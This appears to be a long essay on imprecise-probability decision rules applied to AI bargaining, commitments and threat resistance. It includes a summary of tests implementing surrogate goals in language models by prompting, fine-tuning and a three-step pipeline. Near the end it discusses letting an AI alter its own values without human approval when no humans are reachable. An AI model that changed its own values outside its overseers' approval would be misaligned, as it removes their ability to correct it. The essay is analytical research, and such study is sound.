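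Let p be the probability that the United States wins. Without a deal, it expects 4p and China expects 4(1 − p). If they agree to split the resources evenly, each gets 5,000 units, worth about 3.7. The United States prefers the split if p is below about 0.925, and China prefers it if p is above about 0.075, so both prefer it when p is between those values.

The two countries can agree on a split without exact probabilities, or even compatible ones. Suppose the United States thinks p is between 0.6 and 0.9, and China thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.5. Each country thinks the other is too optimistic, but the split is better for both under every prior they hold, so all four rules favour signing.

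Whether both sides gain from an even split depends heavily on how quickly extra resources lose their value. If each side valued resources by their square root, both would prefer an even split only when p was between about 0.30 and 0.70. If every unit were worth the same, no value of p would let both sides gain. A credal set covers doubt about p but not about what the agent should value, so a deal can pass under every prior and still rest on a mistake about what the outcomes are worth.

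Delay makes agreement harder. Forethought measures the surplus from a deal as the resources left over after each side has received just enough to match the value of its gamble. The surplus is 9,800 units when p is 0.5, 6,016 when p is 0.9, and 879 when p is 0.99. If the two sides expect p to move from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, they expect to lose more than a third of the surplus by waiting. The option to make a deal disappears as the agent learns more, because a country that knows it will win has no reason to share. So waiting does not keep the agent's options open here, although that was one argument for the every-prior rule.

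The winner also has a reason to break the deal. Suppose the United States would keep the deal if it won, but China would keep it only with probability h. The split is then better for the United States if 3.7h(1 − p) > 0.3p. This requires h to be above about 0.08 at p = 0.5, 0.32 at p = 0.8, and 0.73 at p = 0.9. Forethought suggests several ways to make a deal hold. The two countries could grow at the same pace, so that no single breach is decisive, or hand enforcement to AI systems that would act even against the country that built them. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture would work, but none of these methods has a track record at such stakes.

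The main reason to wait is that the parties may not yet be wise enough to decide. A party that comes to understand more may see that the terms it accepted were bad even given what it knew at the time, whereas losing a fair bet doesn't show that taking it was a mistake. Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of owning shares and sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

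A deal can let the parties reconsider later. It might expire after a set period, but the stronger side could then demand better terms, and both sides might race to strengthen their positions before that date. It might instead become void if a future AI model that both sides had agreed on judged it a mistake. A winner would be tempted to invoke this clause, just as a rival would be tempted to trigger the revocation of a revocable demand. The clause is harder to abuse if the model considers only what the parties could have known when they signed, because winning doesn't change that.

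The simplest safeguard is to commit less. Suppose the winner has to give the loser only a tenth of its resources. At p = 0.5, each country then expects about 3.48, compared with 3.70 from an even split and 2 from no deal. This smaller deal provides nearly nine tenths of the gain from an even split, and the winner has much less to gain by breaking its word. Both countries prefer it to no deal whenever p is between about 0.02 and 0.98, and they can put off deciding about the rest of the winner's resources until they understand more.

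## Resisting threats

Unlike an agreement between the United States and China to split future resources, which could benefit both, a threat leaves its target worse off than if the threatener had stayed away. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a declaration that you will respond to the other party's behaviour by doing something you would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, but Schelling calls it a warning if you say you will call the police, because you would want to call them anyway. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the mortgage goes unpaid is also giving a warning, and a borrower who ignores it on principle will lose the house.

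Extortion can look like haggling, since in both cases one side makes a demand and says what will happen if the other refuses. *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes them by comparing each outcome with what would have happened if nobody had made a demand. In extortion, the victim is worse off than in that baseline if it gives in, and the extorter is worse off if it has to carry out its threat.

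Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt that the threatener will do it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes four ways to overcome this doubt. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (or actually be irrational, like Hitler).

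The threatener gains only if the victim gives in. If it knows beforehand that the victim won't, it can only lose by making the threat. A time lock protects a bank for this reason, since robbers gain nothing by threatening a manager who can't open the vault until morning. Schelling points out that the victim can do without a counter-threat if, before the threat is made, it commits unconditionally to what it would have done anyway.

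Refusal doesn't deter a threatener that has already bound itself, that enjoys punishing people, or that never learns the agent's policy. Against such a threatener, an agent that has bound itself to refuse suffers harm it could have avoided by giving in.

### When binding oneself to refuse is worthwhile

Suppose the agent loses 20 if it concedes and 100 if a threat is carried out. These figures are invented, like those for Chicken. A share r of potential threateners are unresponsive, meaning that they threaten the agent whatever its policy and carry out the threat if it refuses. The rest are responsive and threaten only an agent that would concede. The agent's credal set contains every r from 0.05 to 0.35.

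An agent that hasn't bound itself will concede when threatened, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. All the threateners can foresee this, so they all threaten it, and its payoff is −20 whatever r is. If it binds itself to refuse, only the unresponsive threateners threaten it, and its expected payoff is −100r.

| r | Bound to refuse | Unbound | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | −20 | 15 |
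| 0.20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 0.35 | −35 | −20 | −15 |

Refusing is better only if r is below 0.2, which does not hold under every prior in the set. Binding therefore fails the every-prior rule, and the agent stays open to threats. If r is 0.10, the agent loses 2,000 over a hundred encounters by giving in, when it would have lost 1,000 by refusing. Under every prior in the set, at least 65% of those who threaten the agent do so only because it gives in.

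Gamma-maximin also chooses conceding, because conceding has a floor of −20 and refusing has a floor of −35. The two rules agree here, though they disagreed about the mediator's offer, because the default is worth −20 under every prior.

The same reasoning applies to other demands.

| Size of demand | Every-prior rule | Gamma-maximin | Maximality and E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Stay unbound and concede | Concede | Concede |
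| Between 5 and 35 | Stay unbound and concede | Concede | Either |
| Above 35 | Bind to refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A threatener that knows the agent's credal set and its rule can therefore ask for just under 35 and get it. Maximality and E-admissibility allow but don't require the agent to refuse much smaller demands. A threatener is deterred only if it knows the agent will refuse, so the agent still has to pick a policy and make it visible.

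### Bigger threats

If an executed threat reduces the agent's payoff by H instead of 100, refusal is worth −rH, and a cautious agent concedes to any demand below 0.35H. A threatener that doubles the harm to 200 can raise its demand from 35 to nearly 70, even though it is no more likely to carry out the threat. It may lose nothing by threatening more harm, because it never has to punish an agent that concedes.

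Schelling argues that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim. He imagines threatening to blow his brains out all over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. If you know he has arranged to have no choice but to follow through, you will hand over the toast just as you would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs at you.

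A threatener usually finds it harder to convince the victim as the harm grows, though. If doubling the harm from 100 to 200 lowered the top of the agent's range for r from 0.35 to 0.15, the most a threatener could demand would fall from 35 to 30. But the agent has probably seen very few extreme threats, so it has little evidence for lowering the top of its range.

The threatener can also raise the top of the range by behaving erratically. If the top reaches 0.50, the agent will pay up to 50 to avoid a harm of 100. A precise Bayesian would also pay more if its estimate of r rose, but a cautious agent pays more even if the threatener has only made it less sure of r.

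### Refusing some of the time

An agent can also commit to refuse with a certain probability. The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 and an even split is fair. *Probabilistic Negotiation* recommends that a player offered only 3 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 5/7 = 5, the amount it would get from an even split. Because the other player still accepts fairly often, players who sincerely disagree about what is fair can still reach a deal.

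Suppose a successful threatener gains the 20 that the agent gives up, and a threatener that carries out its threat loses 30. If the agent refuses with probability x, the threatener's expected gain from making the threat is 20(1 − x) − 30x. This is positive only if x is below 0.4, so refusing slightly more than 40% of the time deters every responsive threatener. The agent loses an average of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52 to each unresponsive threatener, so the policy is worth about −52r.

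| r | Always refuse | Always concede | Refuse 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 | −20 | −2.6 |
| 0.20 | −20 | −20 | −10.4 |
| 0.35 | −35 | −20 | −18.2 |

Refusing 40% of the time is the best of the three policies under every prior in the set, so all four rules select it. Refusing only some of the time also reduces what a threatener can extract. For a demand of d, the agent has to refuse with probability d/(d + 30), which beats conceding under every prior if d is above 15.5. The agent therefore gives up at most 15.5, compared with 35 when its only alternative to conceding was to refuse every time.

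If the threatener loses c by carrying out the threat, this limit is 0.35H − 0.65c. It falls to zero when c is about 54% of H, and the agent can then justify resisting demands of any size. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that extortion works well only if the threat hurts the victim much more than the threatener, which seems to contradict Schelling. Judging by the model, the effect of c depends on the victim. An agent that must either always refuse or always concede makes the same choice whatever c is, but one that can refuse some of the time can deter a threat with a higher c by refusing less often.

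The policy's main weakness is that the agent may overestimate c. If the threatener loses only 25 by punishing, a 40% chance of refusal leaves it an expected profit of 2. All the threateners then threaten, and the agent loses an average of 52 per encounter, much more than if it had conceded. An agent that thinks c could be anywhere from 25 to 60 should refuse slightly more than 44% of the time, which is worth about −19.4 at r = 0.35 and still passes the every-prior rule. If c could be as low as 20, the agent would have to refuse half the time, which is worth −21 at r = 0.35 and fails the rule. The agent also needs to prove that chance decides whether it refuses, because whenever a threat arrives it would rather concede.

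### Threateners that no policy can deter

A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* compares threateners who don't respond to an agent's policy to boulders. If stepping aside for a boulder has no effect on how many more roll down, even an agent that follows the policy that looks best in advance should step aside. Another comment points out that somebody may have sent the boulder. An extorter could build a machine that never responds to an agent's policy precisely because agents step aside for such machines.

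The model can accommodate this by letting one concession lead to further demands. If an agent that concedes pays m times on average, conceding costs 20m, and binding itself to refuse every time passes the every-prior rule once m reaches 1.75. That happens if each payment has about a 43% chance of bringing another demand. An agent unsure of m has to use the lowest value it considers reasonable, which may well be 1 for a single encounter with a stranger.

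It is tempting to add an exception for boulders. An agent that could recognise unresponsive threateners, and bound itself to pay only them, would expect −20r, which is better than any policy above. But responsive threateners would then have a reason to bind themselves before they met the agent. If they all did so, it would be back to paying 20 every time. (This is also how counterparts in Chicken could exploit the conditional commitment.)

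### Surrogate goals

The agent still suffers a harm of 100 when it refuses an unresponsive threatener. A surrogate goal, the kind of safe Pareto improvement mentioned earlier, might remove that harm by redirecting the threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

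*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs part of his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has made his agent mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds her running the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

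Suppose the agent in the model refuses 40% of the time, and a share s of unresponsive threateners target the surrogate. Its expected payoff rises from −52r to −52r + 40rs. At r = 0.35 and s = 0.5, that is −11.2, compared with −18.2 without the surrogate. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever r and s are, so adopting the surrogate goal passes the every-prior rule if adopting it does not itself lower the payoff. The surrogate also makes misjudging c less dangerous. If every counterpart threatened the agent but all of them targeted the surrogate, the agent would lose 0.6 × 20 = 12 per encounter, which is better than always conceding.

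An agent that always concedes gains nothing from a surrogate goal, because nobody ever carries out a threat against it and it still loses the 20 by conceding.

These results require the threatener to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate, which is as hard to show as any other fact about an AI's motives. They also require the agent to respond equally to both kinds of threat. If it concedes less often when Alice threatens to burn money, she will go back to threatening with advertisements. If it concedes more often, she gains more from threatening than she did before.

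Even if the agent responds equally to both threats, Alice has no positive reason to switch to the surrogate. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. The drawback is that the agent then refuses more often when a threatener ignores the surrogate, perhaps out of incompetence. Another approach is to choose a surrogate that the threatener loses less by attacking. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that this might raise the threatener's demands very slightly. It can also weaken deterrence. If the threatener loses 25 instead of 30 by attacking the surrogate, the agent has to refuse more than 44% of the time to deter responsive threateners, and refusing 40% of the time is no longer enough.

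The agent must not use its new safety to drive a harder bargain either. It should be as willing to concede as it would be if the harm were real. If all threats targeted the surrogate, the agent could refuse every one without suffering real harm. But if it would otherwise have conceded 20, its threateners would lose that 20 and have every reason to ignore the surrogate.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* recommends choosing a surrogate goal that is unrelated to the original goals. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both that goal and her wish to live. Even if the goals are unrelated, a threatener might attack both at once to maximize its threat. A surrogate harm that can grow without limit may be safer than one that either happens or doesn't, because the threatener can then enlarge the threat to the surrogate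 goal instead of adding a threat to the original goals.

Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that private information usually keeps the two sides from knowing exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. Bob may think that burning $100 and buying $100 of advertisements cost Alice the same, when in fact she owns the newspaper and gets the advertisements for almost nothing. The surrogate would then attract few threats. If s might be zero, the surrogate fails the every-prior rule even if adopting it costs very little. If s is at least one half, the smallest gain is 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1 per encounter, so the surrogate passes if it costs no more than that. An expensive surrogate fails under the prior on which unresponsive threateners are rare, whereas constant refusal failed under the prior on which they are common.

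### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can respond equally to both kinds of threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless variant, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

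They compared four methods.

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to respond to threats to burn money as it responds to ordinary threats.
- A three-step method uses separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

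The three-step method separates the conversations so that the model making the decision has no information showing that the threat is harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, that model must respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled twenty answers and estimated how often the model gave in. They then measured the average squared difference between the rate for surrogate threats after the change and the rate for ordinary threats before it. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but the simple prompt did not.

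A small shortfall in refusals could matter to an agent that refuses only as often as it has to. In the model above, if the agent aims to refuse 40% of the time but refuses only 37% of surrogate threats, each threat has an expected profit of 1.5 and the responsive threateners return. Aiming for 44% would leave a margin for error. Above about 46%, though, refusing leaves the agent worse off than conceding under the worst prior, unless enough threats target the surrogate.

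The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model that has learned to object to burning money might, for example, start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour where there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
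| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more often, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method, based on both accuracy and side effects.

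The paper appeared in April 2026, but its models were old by then. The researchers did all their fine-tuning on GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus for the other methods. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better. But the Center on Long-Term Risk reported in April 2026 that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of explanation.

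The ordinary behaviour that the models had to match was partly artificial. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to concede to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The models could also only give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

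The experiment included no threatener, so it tested equal responses but not credibility. The three-step method may also have an advantage in credibility, because a counterpart could audit the short program that passes text between the three conversations, much as it could audit a successor's instructions. The counterpart would still need proof that the agent's owner hadn't bypassed the program.

### Why stop at a surrogate goal?

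Oesterheld himself has raised an objection to the argument for surrogate goals, which the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses. Even if a surrogate goal improves on the agent's original policy, the agent shouldn't necessarily adopt it, because a third policy might be better. For example, if an agent always concedes, adding a surrogate leaves its payoff at −20. Refusing 40% of the time without a surrogate gives a payoff of −52r, which is better under every prior in the set.

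One reply is to look for changes that help regardless of the original policy. In the model, a surrogate goal helps any policy under which threateners sometimes carry out their threats, so the agent can combine it with refusing 40% of the time. The agent doesn't have to settle the refusal rate first, because a successor that minded both harms equally would count each as a loss of 100 and so arrive at the same rate as an agent without a surrogate. The agent could therefore adopt the surrogate before making any other bargaining commitments, which the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks may be necessary.

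Harmless threats may also be easier to make. Spreading false rumours about a restaurant is illegal in many places and invites retaliation, but burning one's own money usually causes less trouble. If a surrogate goal tempts more people to make threats, the agent faces more demands and may lose more through concessions than it gains by avoiding harm. Carrying out the surrogate threat therefore needs to expose the threatener to the same legal and social consequences as the original, and to cost as much money.

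Developers might also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. The company could make an exception for surrogate goals only when the AI cannot reach any humans.

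## When the rule leaves the agent doing nothing

On the wide set of priors, the every-prior rule keeps an agent from binding itself to dare. If as many as 35% of threateners might ignore the agent's policy, the rule also keeps it from binding itself to refuse every threat. Both verdicts are defensible. But an agent with enough doubts may find that no commitment passes the rule, and then it will stay uncommitted in every race and pay every threatener.

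### More doubt, fewer commitments

Because adding priors never raises a commitment's smallest gain over the default, a commitment that passed may later fail, while one that loses under some prior will go on failing however many priors the agent adds. (There is one small exception. A commitment that exactly ties with the default under every prior fails, and it passes if the agent adds a prior under which it is better.)

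Suppose w is the weight given to the possibility that the best guess is worthless. With a best guess of q = 0.10, firm fails once w exceeds about 0.07. With a best guess of q = 0.05, the most favourable value for firm in either set, it fails once w exceeds about 0.12. Even if the best guess were that no counterpart is stubborn, firm would fail once w exceeded 1/6.

More generally, suppose a commitment gains g under the best guess and loses L in the worst state. It passes only if (1 − w)g − wL is at least zero, so w can be at most

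g/(g + L).

For firm, g is 1.4 and L is 10. If L were 100 and g the same, a doubt of 1.4% would rule out the commitment. Ruling out conditional takes more doubt, because its worst case is a responsive counterpart that exploits the exception, and there it does 2 worse than flexible. Its gain at q = 0.05 is 0.475, so it fails only when w is above 0.19.

### How waiting can make the default worse

Inaction takes three forms. Under the every-prior rule, every commitment might fail the test, in which case the agent keeps its default, as Bewley's inertia assumption requires. Under maximality and E-admissibility, every option might be permitted, so the agent gets no guidance. Under any rule, the default might get worse while the agent waits.

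The calculations for Chicken have mostly ignored this last possibility, because a flexible agent got 3 against every responsive counterpart. Suppose instead that a share s of responsive counterparts see that the agent is flexible and bind themselves to dare first. The agent gives way to them and gets 1. Flexible is then worth (1 − q)(3 − 2s) + q. If a firm agent still manages to bind itself before they do, firm is better whenever q is below

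(2 + 2s)/(12 + 2s).

| Share that bind first (s) | Flexible at q = 0.05 | Flexible at q = 0.40 | Firm is better when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.6 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |

Even when every responsive counterpart binds first, firm fails on the wide set, because at q = 0.40 it is worth −0.6 and flexible is worth 1. On a set from 0.05 to 0.25, firm would start to pass once two thirds of responsive counterparts bound first. So a worsening default can lead the agent to act, but only if its priors don't differ too much.

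Conditional benefits more from this. If a share e of responsive counterparts would exploit its exception, its gain over flexible is now (1 − q)(2 − 4e + 2s). Better tools for making commitments credible would raise both s and e. If the counterparts that exploit the exception are exactly those that would have bound themselves against a flexible agent, e equals s and the gain is never negative. In practice, e is probably higher than s. If a counterpart's payoffs mirror the agent's, it gains 4 by binding itself against the conditional commitment and only 2 by binding itself against a flexible agent, so some counterparts will bind themselves only in the first case. Conditional still passes if e is at most (1 + s)/2 under every prior and below it under at least one.

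An agent should work out what the default will be worth after others have moved. It should do the same for a deal whose surplus shrinks with delay.

### When almost everything is permitted

Maximality gives the least guidance when an act's most important effects lie far in the future. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares two charities. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saved a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant the wish of a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation therefore seems the easy choice for a donor who wants to do the most good.

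But saving lives has further effects. It might increase the population, or reduce it, since parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation, and any of these changes could slightly alter the chance of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The long-run effects therefore account for nearly all of the difference in expected value between the charities, and we have too little evidence to assign them exact probabilities. If a reasonable credal set includes even one prior under which granting wishes does more good, maximality permits the donor to grant wishes.

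Mogensen admits there is no proof that the set must be this wide, and appeals to intuition instead. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, takes the long run seriously and doesn't understate our uncertainty.

E-admissibility might rule out granting wishes. Suppose the nets do harm under some prior because they lead to overpopulation. Under that prior, funding family planning should do more good than granting wishes. If some alternative does more good than granting wishes under every prior, even if the alternative differs between priors, granting wishes isn't best under any of them. Mogensen isn't sure such alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have achieved nothing or made things worse.

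A commitment can have inscrutable effects too. Suppose other agents imitate any agent that binds itself, and this adds between −1 and 1 to the value of every commitment in Chicken. On the wide set, the smallest gain from conditional falls from 0.3 to −0.7, so conditional fails the every-prior rule. Maximality and E-admissibility now permit firm, conditional and flexible. The same happens whenever the agent can't tell whether a side effect helps or hurts, and the effect could be larger than the commitment's smallest gain.

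One reply is to estimate the total value of each option anyway and choose the option with the highest estimate. Hilary Greaves calls this the sceptical response, and Mogensen calls it naive. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) explains cluelessness in terms of probabilities that are fragile, meaning that further inquiry could easily change them. An agent with a fragile but exact probability can still say which option looks best today. That helps a donor, who can switch charities next year, more than it helps an agent about to bind itself permanently.

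Defenders of maximality argue that anyone who tries to count every effect of an act for all time should expect few clear answers, whatever rule they use. On this view, an agent that only has to protect its owner's interests in one negotiation will get much more guidance, but only because it ignores everyone else. By contrast, the post *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* argues that even Mogensen understates our uncertainty, because he leaves out alien civilisations and important considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

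### Plans that depend on what the agent learns

An agent that can't justify any single act may still be able to justify a plan. A commenter on the essay by Clifton and DiGiovanni imagines a friend who is about to give $1,000 to alignment research and asks the agent for advice. The friend will give $2,000 if the agent recommends the donation and nothing if it advises against it. The agent has no idea whether such donations do good overall, but it can do research that is equally likely to turn up a small consideration for or against them.

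As an invented example, suppose the value v of each $1,000 could be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the research moves it up or down by 0.1.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Do the research but say nothing | v |
| Always recommend the donation | 2v |
| Always advise against it | 0 |
| Let the research decide | v + 0.1 |

A plan to base the advice on the research is better than silence by 0.1 under every prior. The friend gives $1,000 on average either way, but the plan moves the money from cases where giving looks slightly worse to cases where it looks slightly better. The agent has to adopt the plan in advance, as with the bet on the coin and the lamp. If it waits for a favourable result before deciding whether to recommend the donation, the gain from recommending it is v + 0.1, which could be −9.9, so the agent will say nothing. Dynamic Strong Maximality, which compares whole plans,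 would rule out silence.

The plan passes only if the probability p that the research is favourable lies between 49.5% and 50.5% under every prior. The gain over silence is (2p − 1)v + 0.1, which is −0.9 at p = 0.55 and v = −10. An agent that knew p exactly could adjust the amounts to keep the average donation at $1,000, but one with a range for p could not.

A deeper objection in the same discussion is that the agent could also skip the research. The plan beats doing the research and saying nothing, but doing research has side effects of its own. Also, a small point in favour of alignment research is not the same as a point in favour of this friend giving more money to it, because the donation would have many other consequences. The argument also requires the agent to know which way each consideration points. If it is clueless about that as well, it has no basis for the plan.

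Bargaining is a more promising place for such plans, because the payoffs are narrower and some evidence has a known direction. Suppose an agent with the wide set can run a background check before it meets its counterpart. The check clears 90% of responsive counterparts and 20% of stubborn ones. If the agent is firm with those it clears and flexible with the rest, its gain over staying flexible is

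0.9 × 2(1 − q) − 0.2 × 10q = 1.8 − 3.8q.

This is 0.28 at q = 0.40, so the plan passes on the wide set, where firm alone fails. The check can be fairly crude, because it only has to clear responsive counterparts at least 3⅓ times as often as stubborn ones. However, its error rates have to hold under every prior, and a stubborn counterpart that knows about the check will try to look responsive.

### Commitments that expire

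A short commitment is easier to justify than a long one only if the agent can use what it learns to decide whether to renew. If it learns nothing, binding itself for one encounter instead of ten divides both the gains and the losses by ten, so a commitment that loses under some prior over ten encounters also loses under that prior over one.

Suppose the agent will meet the same counterpart n times. It binds itself to dare the first time. If the counterpart swerves, it binds itself again for each later meeting, and if they crash, it stays flexible from then on. Compared with always staying flexible, it gains 2n against a responsive counterpart and loses 10 once against a stubborn one, for an expected gain of

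2n(1 − q) − 10q.

On the wide set, this trial commitment passes if there are at least four meetings. A permanent commitment to dare fails for any number of meetings, because it loses 2.8 per meeting at q = 0.40.

Four meetings are also enough to make it worthwhile for a responsive counterpart to pretend to be stubborn. If its payoffs mirror the agent's, it gets 4 in total by giving way every time. If it crashes once, it gets −9 and then 5 in each of the other three meetings, for a total of 6. With three meetings, pretending would get it only 1, compared with 3 for giving way. So in this example, the trial commitment starts to pass just when responsive counterparts start to have a reason to defeat it. The commitment is safer against a counterpart that has more to lose from a crash or cares less about later meetings.

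A counterpart that can delay the encounter may also wait for the commitment to lapse. A power to revoke the commitment has a similar weakness, since a rival can try to trigger the revocation, as with the release clause in the bargaining example.

### Ignoring the most extreme priors

Under the every-prior rule and maximality, a single prior at the edge of the set can change the result even when all the others agree, yet the agent can rarely say exactly where the edge is. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that this vagueness suggests there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, and that maximality leaves out some of the outcome-based reasons that can justify a choice.

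Trimmed maximality is a proposal to ignore a small margin of priors at each end of the set. Suppose the agent's set runs from q = 0.05 to q = 0.17, and firm narrowly fails as a result. If the agent ignores 5% of the range at each end, the top of the set drops to 0.164 and firm passes. The agent could use the same margin with the every-prior rule.

Trimming helps only when a commitment narrowly fails the rule. For firm to pass on the wide set, the agent would have to ignore the top two thirds of the range. Supporters of trimming accept this limit and don't expect trimming to settle questions about the far future, where even priors near the middle of the set disagree.

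It also replaces one arbitrary cutoff with another. With a 5% margin, firm passes if the set ends at 0.172 and fails if it ends at 0.174. The result also depends on how the agent describes the range. Suppose the set ends at 0.18. Cutting 5% from each end of the range of q lowers the top value to about 0.174, so firm fails. If the agent instead describes the same set by saying that one counterpart in n is stubborn, cutting 5% from each end of the range of n lowers the top value of q to about 0.159, so firm passes.

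Supporters of trimming reply that keeping every prior is also a choice, and that it lets the least plausible prior block a commitment as easily as the most plausible one. That is fair, but an agent that can grade its priors by plausibility is partway to giving them weights, which brings back Carr's argument for averaging them into one.

For commitments, I think the greater danger is that trimming the extreme priors may remove the only ones that give some disaster a substantial probability. An agent could limit this danger by trimming more priors when a commitment is easy to undo and none when it is permanent. It should also trim the same priors in every comparison. If it may trim a different 5% each time, then with twenty commitments, each could beat the next and the last could beat the first.

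### Using a second criterion

When the rule permits several options, the agent could choose among them by another standard, such as simplicity or the effects it can foresee. The objection is that the choice can then depend on an option the agent doesn't take.

Suppose an agent with the wide set applies maximality first and then picks the simplest permitted option, ranking flexible as simplest, then firm, then conditional. If it can only be firm or flexible, both are permitted and it stays flexible. Now suppose it learns that it could also make the conditional commitment. Conditional is better than flexible under every prior, so flexible is no longer permitted. Firm is simpler than conditional, so the agent binds itself to dare. Learning about a safer commitment, which it didn't make, has moved the agent from flexible to an option that is 2.8 worse under one of its priors.

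The donation example has the same structure. An agent that would rather say nothing than recommend the donation, and would rather recommend it than give conditional advice, ends up recommending it because the option of giving conditional advice rules out silence. One reply is that a second criterion is only meant for cases where the options it ranks highest are all permitted, but this leaves open what to do in other cases. Another is that any alternative would look odd too, since the agent can't go back to an option it knows to be worse than another.

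This problem doesn't arise if the agent applies the every-prior rule before the second criterion. Whether a commitment passes depends only on how it compares with the default, so adding other options doesn't affect it. In the example, the firm commitment fails whether or not the conditional one is on the list, so the agent chooses the conditional one. If the default and the ranking of passing commitments stay fixed, adding an option changes the choice only if the agent chooses the new option. But a second criterion of this kind can't help when no commitment passes.

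### Limiting how many options survive

If an agent can write hundreds of commitments, maximality may permit most of them. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) let the decision maker set in advance the maximum number of options, k, that the rule can keep. They define the regret of keeping option a when b was available as the highest value of E_p[u(b) − u(a)] over all p in the credal set.

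In one version of their rule, the agent picks an option from those it kept, and an opponent then picks the discarded option that causes the most regret. The agent keeps the k options that minimize this regret. In the other version, the opponent picks first, and the agent responds with the kept option that does best against that pick.

The first version gives sensible results when applied to firm, conditional, leaky and flexible on the wide set. If only one option may survive, it keeps conditional, whose largest regret is 0.925 (for not being firm at q = 0.05). If two may survive, it keeps conditional and firm, and the largest regret falls to 0.075. If three may survive, it keeps the three maximal options, which include leaky.

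The list for a larger k may not contain the list for a smaller one, though. In a five-option example from Nakharutai and colleagues, the fourth option is the best one to keep alone, but the best pair is the first and second. The first is a poor choice by itself because the second can beat it by 4. If the agent keeps both, the largest regret for choosing the first is 1.4, slightly less than the 1.5 possible if it keeps the second and fourth. An agent therefore can't build its list by adding one option at a time. The first version also guarantees only that at least one maximal option is kept, and it may keep others that aren't maximal.

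A limit of one ends the agent's indecision but gives up the protection of the every-prior rule. Suppose the agent can only be firm or flexible, and its credal set runs from q = 0.05 to q = 0.25. The largest regret is 1 for firm and 1.4 for flexible, so the agent binds itself to dare, even though this is worse than staying flexible under every prior with q above 1/6.

### A language model that declines to answer

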